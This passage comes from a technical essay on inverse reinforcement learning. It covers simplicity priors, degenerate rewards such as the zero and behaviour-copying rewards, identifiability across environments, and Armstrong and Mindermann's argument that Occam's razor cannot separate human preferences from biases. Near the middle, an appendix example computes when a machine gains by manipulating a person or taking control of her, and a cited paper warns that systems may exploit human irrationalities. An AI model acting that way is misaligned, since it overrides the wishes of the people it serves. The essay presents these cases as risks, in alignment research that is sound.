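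Velez-Ginorio and colleagues' language is a more extreme case. It has no word for "not", so it can't express the ban on C at all, and the detour is chosen by default. They note that people probably do use "not" when they explain behaviour. But adding words doesn't make the choice neutral, because only 2^k rewards can have a length of k bits or less, and a language that shortens some descriptions has to leave others long. Even universal programming languages, which can define any missing word, may rank two particular rewards differently.

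The vocabulary therefore reflects much of the designer's knowledge about what the demonstrator might want. In the storeroom, a designer who knows that C is fragile would include "never" and leave out "aisle", and the shortest reward would be the right one. A designer who chose words to describe routes would get the wrong reward from the same method and data.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) reduces this dependence by learning the state labels together with the reward machine, so nobody has to say in advance which places count as "water" or "room A". The observer still has to decide how many labels and nodes to allow.

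### Rewards written as computer code

Programs can express much more than these formulas and automata, but there are too many to search in order of length. Recent methods use a language model to propose candidates and a separate score to choose among them. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) infers rewards as Python functions from demonstrations. The language model writes a first set of functions and revises them after seeing states they scored incorrectly. An evolutionary search keeps the functions that best separate the expert's states from other states. The score has no term for length, so any preference for short programs comes from the language model.

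GRACE used eight expert trajectories per task on BabyAI, a set of small grid tasks with instructions. It was compared with GAIL, a forerunner of adversarial IRL, which used 2,000. The table shows the success rates of agents trained with each method and of agents trained on the true reward.

| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
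| Open the matching door | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Many tasks at once | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Sapora and colleagues designed the third task so that the language model could not have seen it in public code. GRACE did much worse there than the true reward, which suggests that the model's familiarity with common tasks may explain some of GRACE's success on the others, though one task is weak evidence.

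These functions take a single state as input, and in BabyAI only the last state of each expert trajectory counted as a success. Such a function can detect that the robot has ended up with A and B, but it can't detect which the robot fetched first or whether it touched C on the way, unless the state records this. Code could easily express the whole task, but this scoring doesn't favour programs that do. When an agent trained on a correct function got stuck, Sapora and colleagues had the language model add terms that made the reward rise steadily along the expert's path. This helps the agent learn but makes the program longer, and the instruction doesn't limit the added terms to potential shaping.

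Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, infer behaviour instead of rewards by looking for the smallest program that reproduces what an agent does. They ask a language model for many concise Python programs and use Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that predict the agent's actions, allowing for occasional errors. In a grid world and a household simulator, this method predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than the alternatives, and it predicted how people would play as well as other people did. The simulated agents in the grid world followed ten hand-written scripts, so their behaviour suited a method that searches for programs.

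For routine behaviour, a script can be shorter than a reward plus the planner that turns it into actions, and the script may be enough to predict the next step. The program "turn left at each wall" may predict a guard's patrol perfectly, but it doesn't indicate where the guard would go if someone moved the object being guarded.

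## The zero reward and the reward that copies the behaviour

A script such as "turn left at each wall" can be turned into a reward that is 1 whenever the guard follows the script and 0 otherwise. That reward explains the patrol perfectly but has nothing to do with the object being guarded. A reward of zero everywhere also explains the patrol, because it makes every action equally good. If the demonstrator plans perfectly, rewards of these two kinds exist for any behaviour, even if the observer knows exactly how the demonstrator plans, as we assume here.

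### Excluding the zero reward

The zero reward has a total size of 0, rewards no states, uses no features and can be written as about the shortest possible program. Only a goal-state prior rejects it, because the list of possible goals doesn't include having no goal. An observer who picks the simplest reward that makes the behaviour optimal will choose the zero reward whatever the demonstrator did, because every behaviour is optimal under it.

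Komanduru and Honorio require the policy to beat every alternative by a margin, which excludes constant rewards but may also exclude the intended reward. Suppose an agent on a ten-by-ten grid can move in four directions or stay put, and wants to be in one corner. On 81 of the other 99 squares, two moves lead to the corner equally fast. An observer who insists on a unique best action has to reject the true reward and infer that the agent also prefers, say, going up before going right. A safer condition requires only that the policy beat at least one alternative by a fixed amount in at least one state.

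Amin and Singh's definition of successful identification covers only agents whose reward isn't constant, which seems a minor limitation. An agent with a constant reward has no preferences and may happen to act exactly like one with a goal, so an algorithm guaranteed to recognise the first would misjudge the second.

If the demonstrator is noisily rational, the data usually outweigh a simplicity prior's preference for the zero reward. The zero reward then predicts random action, so encoding each action takes 2.32 bits when there are five to choose from. Under a reward that gives each observed action a probability of 0.8, it takes 0.32 bits. Naming one goal among 100 squares takes 6.6 bits, so a goal that predicts the actions this well gives a shorter total description after four actions. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) complain in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*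 that the standard example of the constant reward has misled people into thinking that rewards can never be identified.

There is an exception when actions have no effect. In a counterexample by Kim and colleagues, every action leads to a random next state, and one state gives a reward 10 higher than the others. The agent can do nothing to reach that state more often, so it acts at random, just as it would under a constant reward. The simplest reward that fits this behaviour is zero, and the mistake shows only when the environment changes so that actions affect the next state.

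### Paying the demonstrator for what it did

For a demonstrator that takes the action π(s) in each state s, the behaviour-copying reward is

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, pair this reward with a planner that considers only the next step's reward, but note that the policy is truly optimal for it. The maximum reward at each step is 1, and following π gives that reward every time, for a return of 1/(1 − γ). A single departure loses exactly 1 and doesn't affect later rewards. In every state, π's action therefore beats every alternative action by exactly 1, so requiring a margin, which excluded the zero reward, does not exclude this one.

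The margin is 1 under any transition rule and any discount factor, which makes the reward useless for transfer. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) aims to carry an expert's behaviour over to new environments, but planning with the copying reward only reproduces the old policy. If the road from A to B closes, the agent keeps trying to walk down it and receives a reward of 1 for each attempt.

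On the ten-by-ten grid, the copying reward is non-zero for 100 of the 500 pairs of square and action, while a goal reward is non-zero in a single square. A count of rewarded states therefore heavily favours the goal reward. The L1 norm favours it less reliably. In a corridor of n squares with the goal at one end and a discount factor of 0.9, a step towards the goal from the far end beats waiting by 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ times the goal's reward. If the required margin is 1, the goal's reward in a 50-square corridor must be about 175, whereas the copying reward gives 1 for one action in each square, a total of 50. The copying reward has the smaller total in corridors of 35 squares or more. A prior on the number of features would count only one for the copying reward if the feature list included "agrees with the demonstrator".

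### The logarithm of the policy

A noisily rational demonstrator has no single action to copy in each state, so a copying reward has to reproduce how often it takes each action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that does this with the formula that Shehab and colleagues use in a version for changing rewards:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (expected v at the next state)

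Here λ is the weight the agent puts on randomness in its own choices, and v is any function of the state. Whichever v the observer picks turns out to be the agent's value function under the resulting reward. Setting v to zero everywhere leaves

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s)

No policy scores higher than π under this reward. The agent's score for a step is the reward minus λ times the logarithm of the probability with which it chose the action. If it follows π, the two terms cancel and every step scores 0. If it follows another policy, its expected score in a state is −λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, a measure of difference that is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The construction requires π to give every action positive probability, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

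With λ = 1, the commuter who walks through the park on 70% of days gets a reward of −0.36 for the park and −1.20 for the other route. The difference is 0.85, the same preference for the park that maximum-entropy IRL found without a penalty. When the agent makes a single choice with no later consequences, a reward that copies the behaviour gives the same preferences as one that explains it.

With longer plans, the true reward and the logarithm of the policy differ. The grid has 500 rewards to find, but the policy has only 400 independent probabilities, because the five in each square must sum to 1. The observer is free to choose the other 100 numbers, the values v. If the demonstrator really wants to reach the corner, one choice of v gives exactly that reward, and v = 0 gives the logarithm of the policy. Rearranging the formula shows that the logarithm of the policy is the true reward with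 the agent's own value function added as a shaping potential, much like the shaped reward that is easiest to learn from.

Despite this relationship, a table of log-policy rewards can still fail on a new map, because its shaping terms were computed for the old one. Shehab and colleagues conclude that recovering an arbitrary reward that induces the policy is not particularly meaningful.

Cao and colleagues suggest that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly choose a constant v, because their formula for the probability of a path treats the demonstrator as caring only about the present step. This claim seems too strong when outcomes are deterministic. Kim and colleagues use the same formula in that case for an agent that looks ahead to the end of the episode, because normalising over whole paths accounts for later rewards. When outcomes are random, they agree that the formula can misdescribe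 such an agent. For the passenger in the broken lift, it would predict frequent visits to the top floor.

### What copying costs in bits

Recording one of five actions takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so a table of the policy on the ten-by-ten grid takes 232 bits. Naming one of the 100 squares as the goal takes 6.6 bits. If the planner breaks ties in a fixed order, the goal determines every action. If it breaks them at random, recording which tied actions the demonstrator prefers takes another 83 bits, for a total of 89, which is still far below 232.

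In a language of tables, the reward that copies the behaviour is about 2²²⁵ times less probable than the goal, because it has to list an action for every square. Copying a noisy demonstrator takes even more bits, since 400 probabilities at 8 bits each take 3,200 bits. The table is shorter than the name of a goal only when there is very little data. Listing the actions seen in two squares takes 4.6 bits, but listing those seen in three takes 7.0, which is already longer than the name of a goal.

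The comparison changes if the language can call a planner. The observer can then write "give reward 1 for whatever the planner would do with goal g". This takes the bits needed to name the goal, plus a fixed number, c, for the rest of the instruction. The table gives the bits needed, leaving out ties and the overhead that both kinds of reward share.

| Language and map | Goal | Copy of the behaviour |
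|---|---|---|
| Tables, 10 by 10 | 6.6 | 232 |
| Tables, 1,000 by 1,000 | 19.9 | 2.3 million |
| Can call a planner, 10 by 10 | 6.6 | 6.6 + c |
| Can call a planner, 1,000 by 1,000 | 19.9 | 19.9 + c |

The same thing happens with any reward, not just goals. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that in a reasonable programming language, a short program can turn a planner and a reward into a policy, and another short program can turn a policy into the reward for following it. Run one after the other, these programs convert any explanation of the behaviour into the copying reward, adding only a fixed length. So no explanation can be shorter than the copying reward by more than that length.

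A fixed difference in length may still be enough. If c is 20 bits, the goal starts out about a million times more probable than the copy. If c is 5 bits, it is 32 times more probable, and demonstrations on the same map will never change the ratio. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that such constants depend on the language and can be arbitrarily large. They also repeat the common view that a reward is usually a much more succinct description of a task than a policy. That is true of tables, but their own argument limits how much shorter the reward can be when both are written as programs.

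The instruction to call the planner must also specify a map. If the planner uses the current map, the agent still reaches the goal after a wall has moved, as an agent rewarded for reaching it would. Strictly speaking, this is then a rule for making a new reward for each map. If the planner keeps using the old map, the agent walks into the wall in its new position. Description length does little to exclude this dangerous version, because mentioning the old map adds no length for an observer who takes that map as given.

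Some behaviour also has a shorter description than any goal. "Always move right" takes one word, or 2.3 bits, whereas specifying one of the grid's 20 rows and columns as the goal takes 4.3 bits. Whether a simplicity prior then favours the reward that copies the behaviour over one that describes a goal depends on how many extra bits it takes to turn a policy into a reward.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

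Many methods never produce the copying reward because they let the reward depend only on the state, so it cannot directly reward an action. Shehab and colleagues note that adversarial IRL often selects state-only rewards because they transfer better to other environments.

For a noisily rational demonstrator, the observer can test the restriction. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward explains the policy exactly when some function v satisfies, for every state s and every action a,

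λ [log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s)] = γ [expected v after a − expected v after a₀]

where a₀ is any fixed action used for comparison. On the grid that makes 400 equations in 100 unknowns, so most policies have no state-only explanation whatever.

When a state-only reward explains the behaviour, it may be unique up to a constant. Call two squares linked if there is a square from which the agent can reach either of them in one step. Cao and colleagues show that, if moves are deterministic, the observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the squares. An agent that may stay put can reach its own square or a neighbouring one in one step, so every square is linked to its neighbours. The whole grid is therefore connected, and no simplicity prior is needed.

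If the agent has to move to a neighbouring square at every step, this fails. When the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every step takes the agent to a square of the other colour, so no link joins a white square to a black one. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1 from that of every black one doesn't change behaviour, because the discounted changes cancel in pairs.

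The restriction to state-only rewards does the most harm when the intended reward is about actions. Suppose a nurse can open a door with her hand or her elbow and uses her elbow 90% of the time. Both actions lead to the same place, so the right-hand side of the equation is zero and a state-only reward has to predict an even split. Her real preference corresponds to a reward difference of log 9, or about 2.2 (in units of λ), which no reward on places can express. Adding the state of the door handle would help if that is what she cares about. Adding a record of the last action and where she took it would also help, but a "state-only" reward could then reward any action, so it could again copy the behaviour.

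Cao and colleagues mention a less strict option for cases where the equations have no solution. The observer puts the v that comes closest to solving them into the general formula. The resulting reward reproduces the policy and, in a sense, depends on actions as little as possible. For the nurse, the preference for the elbow would remain, and the rest of the reward could still be about places. This is also a simplicity preference, and it seems better suited to the problem than banning dependence on actions entirely.

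### One reward for several environments

A second map can rule out the copying reward without any restriction on the reward's form. The reward copied from the first map makes the action the demonstrator took from each square strictly best there on every map. It is therefore ruled out if the demonstrator goes right from even one square on the first map and up from the same square on the second.

If the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, a pooled version of the reward still fits its behaviour. This version gives 1 for either action in that square and for the demonstrated actions elsewhere, so both policies are optimal, though with ties. Further maps add more actions to the pool, and once the demonstrator has taken each action in each square on at least one map, the pooled reward is a constant 1. Requiring a margin rules it out long before then. So does assuming a noisy planner, because under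 the pooled reward such a planner would take either action equally often on both maps.

If the demonstrators are noisy, observing them in two environments that differ enough to meet Cao and colleagues' condition determines the reward up to a constant, unless no single reward explains both policies. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that identification is impossible if shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a check that a computer can run. For two versions of the ten-by-ten grid, the check is whether a matrix with 500 rows and 200 columns has rank 199, one less than the number of columns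 because no behaviour reveals the constant.

Rolland and colleagues find that if the two experts share a map and differ only in their discount factors, the condition is the same as for recovering a state-only reward from a single expert. So a second discount factor does not help on the chessboard where the agent has to keep moving, either.

Unlike the state-only restriction, this approach can recover rewards for actions, including the nurse's preference for her elbow, but it assumes that the reward stays the same across environments. If she uses hand and elbow equally often at home, the rewards for the two actions would have to differ by 0 there and by 2.2 in the other environment, so no shared reward exists. The observer can remove the contradiction by adding "on duty" to the description of the state. But then the two environments have no states in common, and the logarithm of the policy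 fits each of them separately.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts or environments is enough to identify the reward if part of the state develops independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. If customer demand in a shop develops this way, the shopkeeper orders the same stock whether they love busy days or hate them. A preference for simple rewards sets this like or dislike to zero, which does no harm until the shopkeeper can affect demand by advertising.

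The guarantees also assume that the policies and transition probabilities are known exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations need to be well conditioned in practice, and two nearly identical maps will magnify small errors in the estimates. Rolland and colleagues show that limiting the reward to a given set of features makes identification easier, and the smaller the set, the easier it gets.

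### Does every behaviour maximise some reward?

People sometimes object to talk of goals and rewards, arguing that any behaviour maximises some reward. This is correct for a single policy, as the copying reward shows. If the behaviour depends on the past, the state can include the past. If the behaviour is random, the reward can be given for every action the agent ever takes. For a noisily rational agent that tries everything, the reward can instead be the logarithm of the policy.

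The claim fails for some sets of acceptable behaviours. Rolland and colleagues mention earlier work that found tasks no reward can induce. Suppose two guards' posts each have a left and a right door, and the only acceptable policies are "left at both" and "right at both". If a reward on posts and doors makes both policies optimal from either post, then left and right are equally good at each post, so policies that mix the sides are optimal too.

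The existence of a reward that copies the behaviour does not make that reward probable. If we choose a policy by rolling a five-sided die for each square of the grid, a copying reward exists for it, as for any other policy. But describing that reward nearly always takes about as many bits as listing the rolls, so it does not compress the policy. An observer who uses it and has seen 99 squares still has no prediction for the last one, and needs another 2.32 bits to record what happens there.

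Finding a short reward that fits the behaviour is much more informative than finding the copying reward, so the objection is wrong to treat them as equally uninformative. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, rewards of 20 bits or fewer account for at most 2²⁰ of the roughly 2²³² policies on the grid. If one of them predicts all 100 actions, chance is a very poor explanation of the match.

This argument applies only to copying rewards written as tables. A copying reward that calls a planner is also short, and it makes the same predictions on the old map as the reward it was built from. The reasons to think it improbable are the extra c bits, behaviour in other environments, and what we know about the demonstrator. Sometimes that knowledge favours copying. A dancer cares about the steps themselves, as does a trainee who has to follow a safety procedure exactly. An observer who rules out rewards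 for actions, or considers only places as goals, will see the dance as a roundabout way of reaching the spot where the dancer stops.

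## The argument that Occam's razor is not enough when rationality is unknown

Someone who buys a coffee every morning may want the coffee, or may be trying and failing to give it up. Her purchases fit both explanations, so choosing between them requires an assumption about how well she acts on her wishes. The methods in earlier sections fix that assumption in advance, usually that she plans perfectly or makes only random mistakes, but people's mistakes are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider an observer who has to infer the planner as well as the reward, using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. They conclude that this rule isn't enough, but they prove only part of that claim, and their informal argument for the rest is much weaker.

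### One policy and two unknowns

A planner p turns a reward R into a policy p(R). The pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) equals the observed policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the environment and all of π, including what the demonstrator would do in situations that never arise. The observer can therefore already predict every action, and watching for longer would add no information.

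Every reward is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward. To learn anything about R, the observer needs

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summed over planners

and cannot calculate it without a prior P(p). Suppose there is a finite list of candidate rewards, and the observer treats every function from rewards to policies as an equally probable planner. On the ten-by-ten grid with five actions, each reward then leads to π with the same probability, 1 in 5¹⁰⁰. Seeing π leaves the probabilities of the rewards exactly where they were.

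This ignorance can lead a machine that has to act on the demonstrator's behalf to do badly. The regret of its policy is the best return available under the true reward minus the return it gets. Armstrong and Mindermann carry over a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals. Whatever the machine does, some reward gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Let R be the reward with the widest gap in return between its best and worst policies. The machine's regret under R is how far its return under R falls below the best policy's, and its regret under −R is how far that return is above the worst policy's. The two regrets add up to the whole gap, which is the largest possible regret, so at least one of them is half of it or more.

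A machine with a fixed policy can do even worse if rewards can depend on actions. Suppose the true reward is −1 for whatever the machine does and 1 for anything else. With a discount factor of 0.9, the machine gets a total discounted reward of −10 when it could have got 10, which is the largest possible regret for rewards between −1 and 1.

One conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought this result added little to the earlier one and advised them to put more weight on simplicity. That seems right, because a worst case matters less if the observer has reason to think it improbable, and a simplicity prior seems to provide such a reason.

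### Building wrong explanations from the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward. A pair that is 20 bits longer than another gets about a millionth of its prior weight. Demonstrations don't change that ratio between compatible pairs, because all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour.

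The conversion that turned any explanation into the copying reward also works when the planner is unknown. Given a program for any compatible planner and reward, we can run the planner on the reward to get the policy π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of three degenerate explanations. The first combines a reward of zero with a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. The second combines the copying reward with a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third combines the negative of the copying reward with an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

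A fourth conversion, which doesn't use π, reverses the sign of the reward and uses a planner that reverses it back. For example, an agent in a corridor might have a goal five steps to the right and receive a reward of −1 for each step until it gets there. After the conversion, the reward is +1 for each step, but the planner minimises total reward, so the agent still takes the shortest route.

| Planner | Reward | What a machine maximising this reward would do for the person |
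|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Zero | Anything at all |
| Greedy | 1 for acting as before | Keep the person acting as before |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for acting as before | Make the person act in any other way |
| Intended planner with the sign changed | Negative of the intended reward | The opposite of what the person wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if none of these conversions adds more than c bits, and reasonable if that holds for a c that seems intuitively low. They prove that in any c-reasonable language, the three degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. They also prove that the lengths of the negated and intended pairs differ by at most c bits, since negating the negated pair gives back the intended one.

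Neither proof depends on any fact about people. The negated pair is a problem even if the intended pair is the shortest, since "lose 1 per step" and "gain 1 per step" are equally long.

An observer could weight the rewards by their probabilities instead of choosing one. Zero rewards then have no effect on what the machine does, and rewards with opposite signs partly cancel. A machine that maximises the expected reward still pursues the intended reward if that has probability 2/3 and its negative has 1/3, but it pursues the negative if the probabilities are swapped. A two-bit change in relative length swaps them, and the choice of language could easily cause that change.

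### Why explanations with the same predictions are not interchangeable

In physics, two theories with identical predictions are equally useful. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post that follows up the paper, describes invisible angels that push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. No evidence could count against the angels, and an engineer who believed in them would build the same satellites. The post argues that preferences are different. Even if two rewards predict the same human behaviour, a machine that maximises one may do terrible damage by the standards of the other. A commenter gives the example of heroin. People who took it would act as if they wanted it, so a machine could conclude that not taking it is a mistake.

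Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system may mistake people's irrationalities for values and optimise for them. They add that a system that correctly identifies these irrationalities can exploit them.

An appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann describes a machine that can change what a person pursues. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the person's own reward allows a return of 5. The machine could manipulate the person into pursuing something easy, which would be worth a return of 10 to anyone who really wanted it, but it is 99% sure that this person doesn't. Leaving the person alone is worth 5 on either hypothesis. Manipulation is worth 0.01 × 10 + 0.99v, where v is the return that the person's own reward gives for the new behaviour. This exceeds 5 when v is above about 4.95,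 so the machine gains by manipulating anyone whose own return would fall by less than about 0.05.

If the person makes mistakes and earns only 4 of a possible 5, the machine gains by taking control even when it is certain of the right reward. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework cannot yet represent a person's interest in making her own decisions.

### The unproved half of the argument

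The proofs show that some bad explanations are nearly as short as the shortest. Occam's razor favours one of these over the intended explanation only if the intended one is longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove. Their intended explanation is one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they act irrationally. They argue for the conjecture in three ways.

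They first point out how much detail such a pair must contain. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner has to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. Under two of them the person never makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy one she loses exactly 1 at every step.

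Judgements of rationality also vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, people disagree about which answers to a famous puzzle about gambles are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one pair therefore means choosing whose judgement to follow, and the policy doesn't determine whose. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour and haven't found one.

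The conjecture needs the intended pair to be longer than the shortest compatible pair. The arguments above show only that the intended pair is long, and every compatible pair is long because human behaviour is complicated. Suppose a brain contains wants and a procedure for acting on them, biases included, and that describing these is the shortest way to reproduce the person's behaviour. Then the intended pair is the shortest, and each degenerate pair consists of it plus a few instructions. The razor would rank the intended pair above all three degenerate ones, and everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove would still be true.

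The pair can contain information that the policy lacks and still be the shortest description of the policy. For example, the shortest program for the first million digits of the square root of 2 uses a particular method of calculation, which the digits don't reveal.

The argument may also prove too much, because a similar one applies to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions. Empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that happens would fit equally well, and would be only slightly more complex, since the true laws could generate the list. Yet hardly anyone concludes that simplicity is useless in physics. The cases do differ, because a physicist can test the same laws on new initial conditions, while an observer who sees a person's planner work on only one reward cannot run a comparable test.

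Sometimes the reward changes while the planner stays the same. A reader's comment on *Learning human preferences* gives the example of a hockey game in which the teams switch ends. A description that separates what each team is trying to do from how it plays needs only one change for the second period. On the ten-by-ten grid, a policy takes 232 bits to describe and a goal takes 6.6. If an agent has a new goal each day for 100 days, describing it by its policies takes 23,200 bits, while describing it by its goals takes 660 bits plus the length of one planner. The shortest explanation of such an agent very probably contains a planner and a goal. The post's author replies in the comments that the division that shortens a program most need not be the one that separates wants from everything else, and that this is worth investigating empirically.

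### Tastes and biases in a chocolate auction

In two posts of March 2021, Armstrong restates the conjecture as a claim about information. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* holds that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than even her full policy. *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* gives the example of a chocolate auction where it is in bidders' interest to bid their true valuations. Before each round, the auctioneer mentions the number 60 or 0 and describes the chocolate as "sweet" (milk) or "sour" (dark). A bidder offers €50 for milk and €40 for dark after hearing 60, but €30 and €20 after hearing 0.

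She may prefer milk and value it at €40, with dark at €30. Or she may prefer dark by the same amount, while the pleasant word adds €10 to one bid and the unpleasant word takes €10 off the other. Each effect could be a bias, or it could be something she enjoys, such as naming a price close to a number she has just heard. That gives six explanations of the same bids:

| Underlying preference | Effect of the number | Effect of the words |
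|---|---|---|
| Milk | Bias | None |
| Milk | Enjoyment | None |
| Dark | Bias | Bias |
| Dark | Enjoyment | Bias |
| Dark | Bias | Enjoyment |
| Dark | Enjoyment | Enjoyment |

In the third and fourth rows, someone who wanted to please her would give her dark chocolate, even though she always bids more for milk. Picking one of six explanations requires log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits, and Armstrong treats this as the extra information that the policy lacks.

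That figure assumes that the six are equally probable. Under a simplicity prior they aren't, and if the true explanation is the simplest, specifying it takes almost no extra bits. The count is more persuasive with many effects. Suppose a person's behaviour shows 100 effects, of which 10 are biases and 90 are tastes. The rule "they are all tastes" takes a few bits. Listing which 10 are biases takes another 44, so an explanation in which the person is fully rational would be about 2⁴⁴ times as probable as the true one, without being degenerate in any obvious way. If half of the effects were biases, the list would take 96 bits.

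The list is unnecessary if some short rule separates biases from preferences. Such a rule might exist if the brain handles the two differently, since a compact description of the brain would then separate them. But people's judgements about which is which may not match any such division. *Three anchorings* compares three cases where one detail changes what someone pays for chocolate, and calls the first clearly a bias, the second debatable and the third clearly a preference.

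More experiments might help to distinguish a bias from a taste. For example, we could let the bidder choose the number that the auctioneer mentions. If she enjoys bidding close to it, she should choose 0 and pay less, whereas if she knows about her bias, she might choose her own valuation to cancel it. Armstrong replies that an observer can always attribute a further taste to her, for naming her true valuation when asked, and that this looks contrived only because we already assume a good deal about people. He also claims that full rationality will always be the simpler explanation. That claim is too strong, because each added taste makes the reward longer, and after enough experiments the bias may well be the shorter explanation. The copying reward needs no added tastes because it contains the whole policy, but its length therefore grows with the behaviour it has to reproduce.

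### The language and the size of the constant

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that Occam's razor works perfectly in a programming language where the intended pair is the single symbol 0 and all other pairs are extremely long. Their theorem excludes this language because the conversions add a huge number of bits in it. The exclusion seems fair, since a designer who could write such a language would already know the intended pair. A less extreme language, such as one with short words for hunger, pride and embarrassment, is harder to classify because it might favour the intended pair without containing it.

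The reviewer who questioned the regret result also asked for an upper bound on the constant, which could be large because it has to cover all the conversions at once. In Python, once the program has the policy, an indifferent planner (one that ignores its input) and a reward that is always zero take 23 characters, or 184 bits at 8 bits per character. If the intended pair is the shortest, a prior based on that language favours it over the indifferent planner by more than 10⁵⁵ to 1. If the intended pair is 1,000 bits longer than the shortest, which is only 125 characters, the prior favours the indifferent planner by an even greater factor. A more compact language would shrink the 184 bits, but pairs whose complexities are within a constant of each other can still have very different probabilities.

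Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted version had a theorem instead of the conjecture. The theorem assumed that a person's biases add more than five times the constant to the length of the policy, and the reviewer called the choice of five contrived. After reading the response, the reviewer was convinced by the case for the assumption and raised the paper's score. The version with the conjecture makes clearer what remains to be shown.

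### Other measures of simplicity

Planning with the copying reward takes longer than running the policy directly, and the size of the penalty depends on how the complexity measure counts time. To find the best action, the greedy planner checks every action, and for each check the reward function has to compute what the policy would do. With five actions, the policy runs five times. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that include time. If the measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, the four extra runs add only 2.3 bits. If it adds the running time itself, they add about 4,000 bits for a policy that takes 1,000 operations.

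The second penalty is severe, but it doesn't affect the indifferent planner, which runs the policy once. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a way for the greedy planner to avoid it. If the planner can read the reward's source code, it can check whether the code merely compares an action with the policy's choice, and if so run the policy directly. So a time penalty doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. It could still change which pair scores best overall, but whether that would be the intended pair remains an open question.

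Limiting only the reward's complexity fails because the zero reward is as simple as a reward can be, and limiting only the planner's fails because the greedy planner is nearly as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a pair that splits the grid in half can still pass. In the left half, the planner produces π regardless of the reward, and in the right half, it is greedy for a copying reward. The planner and the reward then each encode half of the policy, and neither has anything to do with what the person wants. The negated pair also passes whenever the intended pair does.

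*Predca Vanessa Kosoy's alignment protocol* describes a formula that combines simplicity with success. It makes the probability of a utility function U, which scores whole policies, proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / (share of random policies that do at least as well as the agent)

This deals with two of the problems. Every random policy does as well as the agent by the zero reward, so that reward gains nothing from the division, and nearly every random policy does better than the agent by the negated reward. But the copying reward gains as much as possible. On the grid, about 2⁸³ of the 2²³² policies are optimal for a goal in the corner, but only one satisfies the copying reward, so it gains 83 bits more. If the agent chooses between equally good moves at random, describing those choices uses up the gain. If it has a habit, such as going up before going right, the copying reward wins whenever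 the habit and the conversion together take fewer than 83 bits to describe. A comment on the protocol raises the same worry about people: given enough recorded actions, the formula might assign a person the utility function of acting exactly like a copy of her own brain.

### Looking inside the agent

Two agents with the same policy can work differently inside, and an observer who can see how they work has more evidence than their behaviour. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob might hold, the two remaining tens, would beat her. He has nevertheless been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls.

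She may want the money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from his behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this hand, but we could tell which one she has if we knew which algorithm she was using.

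This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is her estimate of that chance, and nothing in the brain labels it as such. *Learning human preferences* distinguishes between seeing an agent's internal wiring and knowing which parts are its beliefs, its preferences and its procedure for selecting actions. Someone who has only the wiring can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences". They can also treat both parts as only passing information along and assign everything else to the action selector, which is then the indifferent planner again. That labelling is even simpler than the intended one, because it doesn't require specifying the boundaries between the parts.

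Evidence about an agent's internals still narrows the possible explanations of its behaviour once an observer has a rule for interpreting that evidence, but the rule has to come from somewhere other than the agent. *Anchoring vs Taste* constructs two agents that price chocolate identically but process the information differently. Applying the same rule for labelling their parts makes anchoring a bias in the first agent and a preference in the second.

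### Normative assumptions

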